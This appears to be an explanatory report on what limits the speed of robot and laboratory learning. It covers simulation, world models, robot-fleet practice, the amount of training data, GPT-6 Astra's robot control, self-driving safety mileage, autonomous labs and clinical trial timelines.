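Domain randomisation makes use of this tolerance. Developers change the settings from one simulated attempt to the next, rather than looking for the one correct set, and train the policy to get the highest average reward across all of them. *Fifty Failures a Day* paraphrases Jim Fan of NVIDIA, who describes the method as training ten thousand robots in parallel so that the real world is just one more variation.

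In the block example, the simulator might draw a value of μ between 0.1 and 0.5. The block would then slide between 2.6 and 12.8 centimetres. A policy that always reached for the same spot would usually fail, so training favours one that detects where the block has stopped or pushes it more gently.

The best-known early success was OpenAI's robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy entirely in simulation and used it to solve the puzzle with a real five-fingered hand. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, generated increasingly difficult simulated conditions without people having to choose each one. They randomised both the physics and the camera images.

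The policy also had a memory, and it showed signs of learning during an attempt. Memory lets a policy use the result of one push to estimate the friction and aim the next push better. Without memory, a policy has to move in one way that works tolerably for every setting, which can make it slow or clumsy.

Developers of walking robots often train two policies, a teacher and a student, as course slides from Stanford (2026) explain. The teacher receives information available only in a simulator, such as the exact friction and the force on each foot. It learns quickly, but a real robot lacks those measurements. The student therefore learns to match the teacher using only joint angles and motion readings from the last few moments, a process called distillation. If a foot slips, those readings change, and the student can learn to respond as the teacher would.

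None of these methods can make up for something the simulator omits entirely. If the simulator models a cable as a rigid rod, varying the rod's weight and friction won't prepare a robot for a cable that bends.

### Simulators learned from data

With a world model, developers don't have to write down how cables bend. They train a neural network on recordings to predict what happens after each action, and a policy then practises in the simulation those predictions create. The network can learn effects that nobody has equations for, but it has little data to base its predictions on when an action leads to a situation the recordings don't cover.

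Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft in this way. Its training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict the next frames of the game from 2,541 hours of recordings, which included the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The researchers added outputs to the network, so that it also learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task.
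3. The policy practised in the imagined game, starting from moments in the recordings, and reinforcement learning made successful actions more likely.

The policy did not play the real game until testing. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or seven games. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which takes around 24,000 actions. Imagined practice improved on plain imitation most at the hardest stages. The success rate for diamonds was low, but the result shows that a policy can reach a distant goal without any real practice of its own.

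Dreamer 4 could practise the later stages directly because it started from recorded moments, as if from a saved game. Its imagined worlds were much less reliable over long stretches, because the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds. A person playing inside the world model completed 14 of 16 short tasks, but inventory items sometimes changed by themselves.

The imagined game ran at 21 frames a second on one graphics chip, and the real game runs at 20. Each copy therefore practised at about normal speed, so almost all the compression had to come from running many copies. A physics engine that handles thousands of simple bodies at once needs much less computing per hour of practice.

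Recording the 2,541 hours of video would also take one player more than a year at 40 hours a week, although 100 players could do it in just over 25 hours each. Most of the video didn't need a log of the player's actions. With logs for only 100 hours, the world model was 85% as accurate as the full version on one measure of how well it responded to actions, and just as accurate on another. This matters for robots because the internet has many videos of people doing things but few records of motor commands.

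*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the idea to a real robot arm. The model first learned from a collection of ordinary video that drew on more than a million hours of footage, then from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with a record of its movements. It had no trained policy. A person gave it a picture of the goal, and for each movement the system:

1. proposed 800 possible movements
2. predicted the result of each one, as a compressed description of the scene
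3. kept the movements whose results were closest to the goal and proposed new ones around them
4. repeated this ten times, made the best movement and looked again.

The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, and compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation. Each figure below is the average of ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
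|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

For the last two tasks, the researchers also gave the system pictures of the intermediate stages, which may be why the scores are higher than for grasping alone. The system needed this help with longer tasks because its prediction errors build up with each step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

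Simulation reduced the practice the robot needed beforehand to 62 hours of data, which is very little for a skill that carries over to new laboratories. But it also made the robot slower than real time at work, because the system spent 16 seconds planning each movement. A task with 18 movements therefore took nearly five minutes of calculation. With Cosmos, a world model that generates full video, each movement took four minutes and the whole task took more than an hour.

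A policy trained inside the world model would avoid that wait because it could act immediately. *World-Gymnast* trains robot policies this way, starting from a model that already turns images and instructions into movements. Embodied AI 101 describes a similar method that researchers at ETH Zürich developed for legged robots. Their Robotic World Model learns to predict long stretches of movement, and policies trained inside it run on real robots without further training.

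### Why walking came first

A walking robot mostly has to control its own body, which the manufacturer has measured and which doesn't change from day to day. It touches the world only with its feet, and each contact is brief. If one step lands badly, the next can correct it. On many surfaces the robot doesn't need a camera, so errors in simulated images don't matter. The 2021 walking experiment also needed only simple inputs and a fairly simple reward.

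Robot hands have to handle objects that differ in shape, weight and slipperiness. The fingers stay in contact with them for a long time, and a hand can't try again with a glass it has dropped and broken. In V-JEPA 2's tests, the arm reached a position in every trial but often failed once it had to hold something. To grip a cup, it had to put one finger inside and close on the rim, so slightly inaccurate movements missed. A box was easier to approach, but the fingers had to open wide enough to fit around it.

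The boundary between the two kinds of skill isn't fixed. Turning a Rubik's cube requires constant contact, but simulation was enough for that in 2019, with one well-known object and a lot of engineering. Lee still found in November 2026 that Figure's approach to walking worked less well for many other tasks.

### Vedder and Levine

Researchers disagree about whether simulation will overcome this. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), has "a high degree of confidence" that it will, through a process called real-to-sim-to-real. Developers would rebuild real scenes inside a traditional physics engine, train the policy there with reinforcement learning, and move it back to the real robot.

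Vedder argues from the history of language models, which first learned by imitating text and became fluent but unreliable. Imitation encourages a model to guess confidently when it lacks the answer, and gives it little incentive to learn what its own actions cause. Reinforcement learning reduced both problems, and most training computation now goes into it. Vedder thinks robot models are still at the imitation stage. People can correct a robot's attempts one by one, but that would take far too much work to repeat for every new task. Simulated practice would provide the missing trial and error.

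Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is much more doubtful about substitutes for real data. In the essay "Sporks of AGI", he compares them to a spork, which can serve as a spoon or a fork but does neither job very well. He criticizes simulations, videos of people, and hand-held grippers that people use to record demonstrations.

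Levine argues that training on a substitute for real data, such as simulation, helps only as far as what the model learns carries over to the real robot. A more capable model is better at telling simulation from reality, so it can learn to behave differently in each. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but this removes information it could have used. Levine concludes that substitutes should supplement real data, not replace it.

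Levine added a more general argument in an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). Simulated experience lets a system rehearse and compare possible actions, he argued, but new information about the world has to come from outside. When Patel asked why robots couldn't learn from simulators as pilots do, Levine replied that pilots use the simulator knowing they will have to fly a real aircraft, whereas a model trained on both simulated and real data just has two tasks to master.

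Levine is right about information, but a learner may mostly need practice. AlphaZero started with the complete rules of chess and still needed a great deal of practice. Similarly, a robot with an accurate simulation of a cable still has to work out how to thread it through a hole. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can make the rules accurate enough for messy physical tasks.

Recent results support Vedder's case. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that captures a real robot, its surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, and turns them into a simulation. It then varies the lighting, clutter, physics and camera position. Policies trained only in these simulations routed cables, moved test tubes and picked single pencils out of a pile, and five of them ran on real robots for an hour each without help. Physics engines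 have handled cables and cluttered piles badly, so the results count against a strong version of Levine's view.

They cover specific tasks, each with its own reconstructed scene. An hour is also a short test of reliability. At one attempt a minute, an hour without failure means 60 successes in a row, which rules out only failure rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence. The policies trained on no real data, but the simulations were built from real scenes and demonstrations, which is consistent with Levine's point about where information comes from.

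Levine's prediction that stronger models will gain less from simulation needs a different test. One reader of the essay proposed adding increasing amounts of synthetic data to see whether performance on real robots falls. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) comes fairly close to that test. It trained policies on a mixture of simulated and real data from many tasks, then tested them in blind, randomised trials. These policies were more robust than single-task ones and learned new tasks from a fraction of the data, so mixing in simulation evidently did no great harm. But the study compared training on many tasks with training on one, so it doesn't show how much the simulated data contributed.

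Vedder and Levine both want a robot's training to start with real data. Vedder wants it for the imitation stage, and gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which can control robots on basic tasks without special training after learning from first-person videos of people and recordings of remote-controlled robots. Levine accepts that synthetic practice becomes useful once a model has a good foundation in real data. They disagree about how to get from a robot that works most of the time to one that works nearly always. Vedder would have it practice in a simulator, while Levine would put it to work and let it learn from that. Levine kept this emphasis in a May 2026 interview with Heater, *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*.

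Vedder's plan seems more likely to work for jobs such as packing boxes, where a company can scan the scene and repeat the same task thousands of times, than for the robot Levine wants, which would run a household for six months on a few instructions. A household simulator would have to include the people who live there, and most surprises would be things nobody had thought to simulate.

### Fitting and checking the simulator

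Every simulator needs real measurements to begin with. Developers move the robot, record what happens and adjust the simulator's settings until its predictions agree with the recording. In the notation used above, they look for the settings that minimise

sum over time of (real next state − f(real current state, action, settings))²

If no simulator settings give a good fit, the equations are missing something, and developers can add a learned correction. Duckietown (2025) describes ReDRAW, a system that trains a world model in simulation, uses a small amount of real data to learn how the real dynamics differ, and then trains the policy in the corrected model. It worked on a small robot that follows a lane by camera. *Simulation Distillation* does something similar for walking and precise handling. It keeps what was learned in simulation about which situations are valuable and refits only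 the part that predicts what happens next, so the robot doesn't have to relearn the whole task.

This can save a lot of real time. A few minutes of pushing blocks may be enough to estimate friction, and the policy can then practise for years of subjective time in a simulator that uses the estimate. But the policy may discover movements that the measurements didn't cover. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including movements that only work because of mistakes in the simulator, so developers have to test the new policy on the real robot, correct the simulator and train again. If ten rounds are needed and each test takes two days, the tests take 20 days however fast the simulator runs.

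Simulation can also shorten testing. World Labs tested each version of a policy in 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones on a task where one robot arm passes a cube to the other. The versions ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robots, so developers could discard weak versions without trying them on hardware. At a minute per trial, 2,000 real trials would take one robot 33 hours, and 100 would take less than two.

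Simulation saves less real-world practice when a robot has to be very reliable. If a robot completes 100 real trials without a failure, developers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3%. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, they would need about 3,000 real trials without a failure, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. Simulated trials can't fully replace these, because the rare failures may come from things the simulator leaves out.

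Developers can split this testing among many robots, so the 50 hours add more expense than delay. Extra robots don't shorten the wait when the effect they need to measure is slow. A simulator could compute a year of wear on a gripper's rubber pads in a minute, but developers first have to measure pads that have been used for a year, or find a faster way to wear them out that has the same effect.

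## How fast can robots learn when an hour of practice takes an hour?

A real robot gets one hour of experience per hour, no matter how fast the chips that run its policy are. Its speed-up is 1, so all its practice counts towards the real-time share of learning. Developers can save time by using more robots, or by giving each robot a better start so that it needs less practice.

### Why a physical trial keeps its length

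A robot arm can move faster, but only up to a point. To cover the same distance in half the time, it has to accelerate four times as hard, which takes four times the force, and it hits anything in its way with four times the energy. Higher speed also changes the task. Water spills out of a cup that moves too quickly, and a dropped sock takes just as long to reach the floor however fast the arm moves.

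After each attempt, somebody usually has to put the objects back before the robot can try again, whereas a simulator restarts instantly. Somebody also has to watch for accidents and judge whether the attempt succeeded. Parts wear out too. Newman (2026) writes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that some companies have packed thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for heavy use. A single failed attempt can destroy a component or the whole machine, according to Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, whose July 2026 talk appears in 董's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青：先跨过数据、表征与闭环“三堵墙”*.

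The amount of practice a fleet gets in a day is

robots × working hours × share of those hours spent practising

A hundred robots can make a hundred attempts at a three-minute task in three minutes, but any attempt that builds on those results takes another three minutes.

### From grasping to making tea

About a decade ago, Sergey Levine and others at Google filled a conference room with robot arms that picked up objects all day. In one experiment, between 6 and 14 arms made more than 800,000 attempts in two months. In a later project, QT-Opt, seven robots made about 580,000 attempts, and the resulting policy grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time.

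In an interview in 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), Levine recalls that the arms learned to pick up all kinds of things, but that this was a poor starting point for learning anything more complicated. Levine partly blames having the arms learn from scratch, comparing it to asking someone who has never seen furniture to assemble some from IKEA.

Later systems start with help from people. HIL-SERL, which Levine and three colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, begins with a few demonstrations. The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong, and the policy learns from both the robot's attempts and the corrections. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, it succeeded almost every time at precise jobs such as assembling parts. But every task needs its own policy, trained separately.

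Physical Intelligence, the company Levine co-founded, went further in 2025 with π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It learned from many robot recordings before it practised particular jobs. During practice, a second network estimated how well each attempt was going, and training then favoured the actions that had raised this estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this training more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

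π\*0.6 collected a batch of experience, trained on it and only then went back to work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, removed that wait by updating the policy while the robots worked. They used 16 of AgiBot's two-armed robots to train one policy on eight tasks. Four involved restocking shop shelves, and the others were making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours in total, the average score was 95%.

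On the four long tasks, the policy scored 91%, compared with 68% for one that had only imitated people. The scores give credit for each completed step, and half credit if the step needed a second try, so the robots didn't necessarily finish 91% of the drinks. The policy needed little practice. Three robots worked on each long task, and at four minutes an attempt they could have made at most about 180 attempts at it in four hours, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess.

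The policy could learn from so few attempts because Wang and colleagues had trained it before the four hours began. They used demonstrations, earlier robots' successes and failures, and recordings of people deliberately exploring what could go wrong. This earlier training alone brought the score on the long tasks to 79%.

### What extra robots buy

In an earlier experiment, AgiBot's *SOP* (2026) measured how much sooner a policy reached 80% success when more robots contributed. The last column below is the time multiplied by the number of robots.

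| Robots | Time to reach 80% | Total practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 minutes | 2.9 robot-hours |
| 2 | 127 minutes | 4.2 robot-hours |
| 4 | 72 minutes | 4.8 robot-hours |

Four robots cut the wait by 59% but needed 65% more practice in total. Large batches in a computer involve the same kind of trade-off, but here the extra experience takes up robot time and human attention. The four-robot policy also had a higher final success rate, 92.5% after three hours compared with 80.5% for the single robot, perhaps because a policy trained on one machine learns that machine's quirks.

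The largest test so far used 96 robots. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, taught a fleet to pack a phone, a charger, a cable, a case and a manual into a box and close it. The policy first learned from demonstrations and human corrections. After that, people no longer showed it what to do, and it improved as follows:

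1. The robots tried the task, and a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. For each failure, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end.
3. It searched the successful attempts for moments when the scene and the robot's joints looked most similar, and usually picked ten.
4. Training then made the policy imitate what the successful robots did at those moments more often than the rest of their actions.
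5. The robots received the updated policy and carried on.

With 16 robots and training that drew equally on all successful moments, the search raised the policy's success rate from 64.2% to 86.7%.

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for the operators' lunch. The robots made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours, and their success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. One robot working the same hours would have needed 96 days to collect that much practice. People who controlled the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time on this task.

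Each attempt still took about 3.2 minutes, or about 4.1 including the pause before the next one. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment. The average robot made about 100 attempts during the day and the busiest made 222, so the longest chain of attempts, each building on the last, can't have been much more than 200. At 4.1 minutes per attempt, a chain of 1,000 would take about ten such working days, however many robots were used.

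A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time because the other robots kept working. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's timings under a rule that every robot had to finish an attempt before the policy could update, and found that the fleet would have completed only a third as many attempts.

This experiment gave every robot the same amount of time, so larger fleets collected more experience. It therefore shows that 96 robots learn more in a day than 16, but not whether 16 robots could have caught up in six days. With only eight robots, the updated policy did worse than the starting policy.

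| System | Robots | Practice on the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 1 | 1 to 2.5 hours | nearly perfect, with a separate policy for each task |
| AgiBot's SOP | 4 | 72 minutes | 80% success |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 4 hours | average score of 95% on eight tasks |
| Yu and colleagues | 96 | about 7 hours | 98.3% success at packing phones |

The rows show that a fleet can refine a skill within a day if it starts with a policy that already works some of the time. The tasks differ too much to show a trend in learning speed, and the practice times leave out the demonstrations and earlier training, which took much longer.

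A success rate of 98.3% isn't always enough. At the fleet's pace of 24 boxes a minute, it would mean a badly packed box every two and a half minutes. The measurement comes from 120 tests with two failures, so the true rate could be between about 94% and 99.5%. AgiBot has reported 99.99% success over nearly 65,000 operations on a factory line in Nanchang, but that line repeats the same few movements all day. The company also claims, according to The Robot Report, that new factory skills take minutes to train instead of weeks.

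### Is there enough recorded experience?

A better starting policy has to learn from recordings. These are usually made by teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task while a computer stores the camera images and the robot's movements. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that this is expensive because every hour of data takes an hour of both a robot's and a person's time. It is also clumsy, since the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, and much of the data turns out to be useless.

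Filming people is much cheaper. The robot company Figure pays the public to record themselves cooking, cleaning and working. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, its app receives 30 minutes of video every second. That makes 43,200 hours a day, or the 4.9 years that the company reports. The app had more than 44,000 weekly users, so each would have to upload about an hour a day on average. The total includes poor videos, fakes and near-duplicates that Figure later removes.

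Estimates of what exists and what robots need vary enormously.

| Quantity | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Video uploaded to Figure in a day | 43,200 | 4.9 |
| Robot data the whole industry has gathered, according to Wang Xiaogang of ACE Robotics | 100,000 | 11 |
| Training data at one company, Dyna Robotics | over 200,000 | over 23 |
| Data needed for robots that work "out of the box", according to Yao | 100 million | 11,400 |
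| Time a person would need to read a large language model's training text, according to Ken Goldberg | 880 million | 100,000 |

One company can't have twice as much data as the entire industry, so these people must be counting different things. Wang may be leaving out video of people, for example.

Yao's 100 million hours is an order-of-magnitude estimate for robots that understand open-ended requests and complete common tasks 70% to 80% of the time. More reliable robots could need more. Yao also runs a company that sells robot data, which gives him a reason to think robots need a lot of it. The lifetime anchor assumes that a person takes 32 years to reach peak productivity, or 280,000 hours including sleep. Yao's figure is about 360 times as long, and an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would need far fewer hours.

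If any kind of recording counted, Figure could collect 100 million hours in a little over six years at its current rate. The company says it is on a path to 100 times that rate, which would cut the time to 23 days. The 15,000 robots AgiBot had built by June 2026 could also record that much in about two years and three months, if all of them recorded eight hours a day. The amount of data needed therefore seems unlikely to delay progress in robot learning for decades.

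The type of data matters more. A video of someone tightening a lid doesn't record how hard they twisted, and it can't show what would have happened if they had twisted harder. Xu Danfei of Georgia Tech, whose team has collected about 20,000 hours of first-person video, told the same conference as Yao that people and robots also differ in viewpoint, joints, range of movements and contact with objects. Xu doesn't think such video can replace recordings from real robots, but still considers it valuable because people do things that remote operators find difficult, such as kneading dough or opening a door with an elbow.

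Levine also thinks the order of learning matters. Someone who has salted food can watch a cook pick up a salt shaker and understand what is happening without following every muscle. Levine likewise expects a model with a solid base of robot experience to learn more from videos than a model that starts with videos and adds robot experience later. V-JEPA 2 learned from video first and could still pick up and place a cup, so starting with video can work for simple movements. The result doesn't show which order is better.

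A robot's own attempts can also improve its policy far more than other recordings do. AgiBot found that three hours of practice improved one of its policies by about 30%, while 80 more hours of prior training data improved it by only 4%. The practice concentrated on the mistakes the policy was making. Practice would probably have helped less if the policy had started with no data, since AgiBot also found that policies with more prior training performed better after practice.

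Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that data alone is enough. In 雷峰网's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*, he notes that Tesla has about 50 times as many miles of driving data as Waymo, but Waymo's self-driving cars often do better on measures such as how rarely a human has to take over. Goldberg credits conventional engineering for the difference, although Waymo's laser sensors may also explain part of it.

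### A language model with a robot arm

Some robot skills need no practice at all. This became clear in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that turned out to be able to control robot arms. It uses camera images to choose where the gripper should go next, and ordinary software works out how to bend the joints. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm, improving over five attempts. Astra also briefly led a benchmark of robot control, ahead of models built for the purpose.

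The results depend heavily on the task. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The block can land anywhere in the bowl, but the puzzle piece has to line up almost exactly.

In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) reports tests he ran for the data company Toloka on a two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the movements directly from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test. So seeing the scene and adjusting its own movements apparently mattered a great deal. Each attempt cost about $5.

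The broadest test is the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 benchmark, which has 16 tasks for two-armed robots, including using tools and handling cloth. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that Astra completed 19.6% of the attempts and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. A complete test repeats each task 30 times, and the 480 attempts take a day with six robot stations running at once.

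Astra hadn't trained on these tasks but, by Vedder's account, it had learned from recordings of remote-controlled robots. The hours people spent controlling those robots may therefore have already supplied some of the experience that a robot would otherwise have to gather itself.

Robots learn more from practice when they start with a higher success rate. At a success rate of 1%, most groups of 16 attempts contain no success to learn from, but at 41% almost every group contains several. The Ember-0 average covers tasks with very different results, though, and a robot that can hardly ever fit the puzzle piece would still start from near zero. Models built for robots also benefit from experience on other tasks. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), Generalist AI's GEN-1 needs about an hour of data from a particular robot to learn a new task, and succeeds 99% of the time on some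 tasks.

Astra also can't keep up with the world. It often pauses for several seconds to plan its next movement. When one experimenter had it control a walking robot directly, which required 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds. A small, fast model distilled from Astra could handle quick reactions, but somebody would have to check it on real hardware. Researchers are divided on whether general models will replace specialised ones. OpenAI seems to favour general models, since it dissolved its separate robotics team in November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026).

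### How many miles does it take to trust a car?

A self-driving car needs much less driving to learn to drive well than to show that it is safe. In a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

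Suppose that a car has exactly that death rate, r, and that deaths happen independently of one another. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than r, the cars must drive far enough that a car with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of getting through without a death. This means

n = ln(20)/r = 3.00/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

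Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet that drives day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Each car covers 219,000 miles a year, so 100 cars cover 21.9 million and 10,000 cars cover 2.19 billion.

| What the test has to show | Miles | 100 cars | 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no deaths during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years | 46 days |
| The same, with one death during the test | 435 million | 20 years | 73 days |
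| The actual death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 4 years |

The last row takes so many miles because a precise estimate of the death rate requires a test long enough to include about 96 deaths. Cars that spend half their time parked or charging would need twice as long in every case.

Goldberg put Tesla's total at about 9 billion miles in 2026. His ratio of 50 to 1 implies about 180 million for Waymo, two-thirds of the 275 million in the first row. The ratio is approximate and Waymo has kept driving since, so Waymo may now be near or past 275 million. Tesla's total is larger than the 8.8 billion in the last row, but people were supervising most of that driving, so the total doesn't measure how often the software would have killed someone on its own.

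Waymo's miles are also an imperfect version of the RAND test. The cars drive mainly in selected cities, while the national death rate also covers country roads, bad weather and drunk drivers. Waymo has also kept changing its software. If a major change makes the old record unreliable, the count has to start again, and a fleet of 10,000 cars would need about 230 days to test five such changes one after another. Minor crashes happen much more often than deaths and so give an answer sooner, but a car that has fewer minor crashes might still be worse at avoiding fatal ones.

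## Why can laboratory and clinical experiments not simply be run faster?

Ten thousand cars can cover in weeks the distance that a hundred cars cover in years, because it doesn't matter which car drives which mile. Many experiments can't be sped up by dividing the work this way. Bacteria need about a night to grow into a visible colony, whether a laboratory has one dish or a thousand.

The time an experiment takes has four parts, and each has its own remedy.

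| Part | In a laboratory | In a clinical trial | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling | weighing, mixing and moving samples | examining and treating patients | robots, more staff |
| Queueing | waiting for a free machine or a delivery | finding patients, waiting for permission | more machines and sites, better planning |
| Analysis | working out what the sample contains | checking and comparing the records | software |
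| The process itself | a reaction, the growth of cells | the course of the disease | harsher conditions or an earlier measurement, if either is reliable |

Engineers can sometimes speed up the process itself. They can test whether a metal part survives ten million bends by bending it 50 times a second for 56 hours, although the part might take years to reach that number in use. Manufacturers age packaging in warm chambers, using the rule of thumb that chemical reactions run twice as fast for every extra 10 °C. By that rule, five years of ageing takes seven and a half months at 30 °C above normal. But a part in use also rusts between bends, which a 56-hour test leaves out, and too much heat sets off reactions that would never happen on a shelf. Biological processes can be sped up much less. Human cells die at 67 °C, so warming them by 30 °C can't make them grow eight times faster.

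### Seven hours in the furnace

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders that computer calculations predict to be stable. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023) put its capacity at 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person can process. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it runs:

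1. Software trained on published recipes proposes up to five sets of ingredients for a target material, and a temperature.
2. Robots weigh out the powders and mix them for nine minutes.
3. A robot arm loads the samples into one of four furnaces, each of which holds up to eight.
4. After heating, another arm takes the product to be ground up and scanned with X-rays for eight minutes.
5. Software works out from the X-ray pattern which compounds are present. If the target makes up less than half of the product, a second program chooses what to try next.

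The furnace first warms to 300 °C at two degrees a minute, so that certain ingredients can react before they evaporate. It then heats faster and holds the final temperature for four hours. For a recipe at 900 °C, this takes about seven hours before cooling starts. Mixing and scanning together take 17 minutes, so faster robots would hardly shorten each experiment.

The robots' advantage was keeping the furnaces busy day and night. The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made 36 of its 57 targets. If anything, the furnace time was too short, since slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets that the lab clearly failed to make. When the researchers reground some of those products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they made two more of the targets.

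The original paper reported making 41 new materials. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the products, including two made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They thought two thirds were probably known compounds in which different kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The predicted versions had each kind of atom in its own positions, but the two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

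More than a year after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in an *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which accounts for some of the remaining disagreement with Leeman and colleagues. It no longer makes the novelty claim, but the laboratory's speed is not in doubt. The weak point was the analysis, because each scan took eight minutes but experts were still arguing about what the scans showed long afterwards. A learner that misreads its results this way can also choose the wrong next experiment.

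### Six rounds in six months

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave a language model, GPT-5, more of the scientific work. It had to find a cheaper recipe for making a fluorescent test protein by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses a mixture of broken-up bacteria, DNA, salts and fuel instead of living cells.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Software rejected any design the laboratory couldn't carry out. Robots then dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the mixtures glowed. GPT-5 received the results, wrote an interpretation of them and designed the next round.

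Over six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures, or about 200 a day. The main search took six rounds of roughly 1,700 to 7,800 mixtures each. The cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. But when the researchers used one of the winning recipes to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts visible on a standard test.

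Done one at a time, 36,000 incubations of 20 hours would take 82 years. The laboratory couldn't run every plate in a round at once. If it could have, the six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation out of the six months. At busy times, plates sat in the incubator for up to 30 hours. People also had to prepare and load the liquids and buy ingredients that GPT-5 specified. In the first round, copies of the same mixture gave results that varied by more than 40%, so Ginkgo's staff reworked the stock solutions. The last three rounds took only two months in total, and much more compression seems possible before the 20-hour incubation becomes the limit.

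It is harder to say how much GPT-5's judgement contributed. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the model first had a computer, internet access and the paper describing the previous record, but people had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* emphasises that GPT-5 needed only three rounds to set a record once it had the tools and papers. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, credits round-the-clock experiments and data shared across a hundred parallel hypotheses, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*. Measuring the model's contribution would require a comparison search in which a human or a simpler program chose the same number of mixtures.

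### Where ten years of clinical trials go

A new drug usually passes through three phases of trials in people. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives typical durations for 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Main purpose | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | check safety and find a tolerable dose in a small group | 2.3 |
| Phase II | look for signs that the drug works | 3.6 |
| Phase III | compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in a large group | 3.3 |
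| Review | regulators examine the evidence | 1.3 |
| Total | | 10.5 |

The total has changed little since. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, using figures from the research company IQVIA.

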